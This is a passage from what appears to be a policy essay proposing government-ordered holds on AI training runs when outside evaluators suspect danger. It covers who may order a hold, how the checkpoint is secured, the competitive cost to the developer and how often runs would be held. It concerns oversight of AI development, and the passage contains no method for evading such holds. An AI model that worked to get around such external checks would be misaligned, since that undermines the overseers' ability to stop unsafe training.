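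A government could use both rules, letting either body order a short hold but requiring both to agree to a longer stop. During a hold, the developer would pause the run and keep the checkpoint secure. This is much like OpenAI's 30-minute rule, but with outsiders in charge and more time to investigate. The hold would also reduce the delay, because the evaluators could act on a suspicion before finishing a report.

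If the hold lasted two weeks, rivals' time horizons could grow by about 9% while the developer waited. On these numbers, about one run in five would be held, and nine in ten of those runs would be safe. Developers might accept that if every rival were subject to the same rule. They would have good reason to resist it if the government could hold one company's run while letting its competitors continue, or if nobody had to explain afterwards why the hold began and ended.
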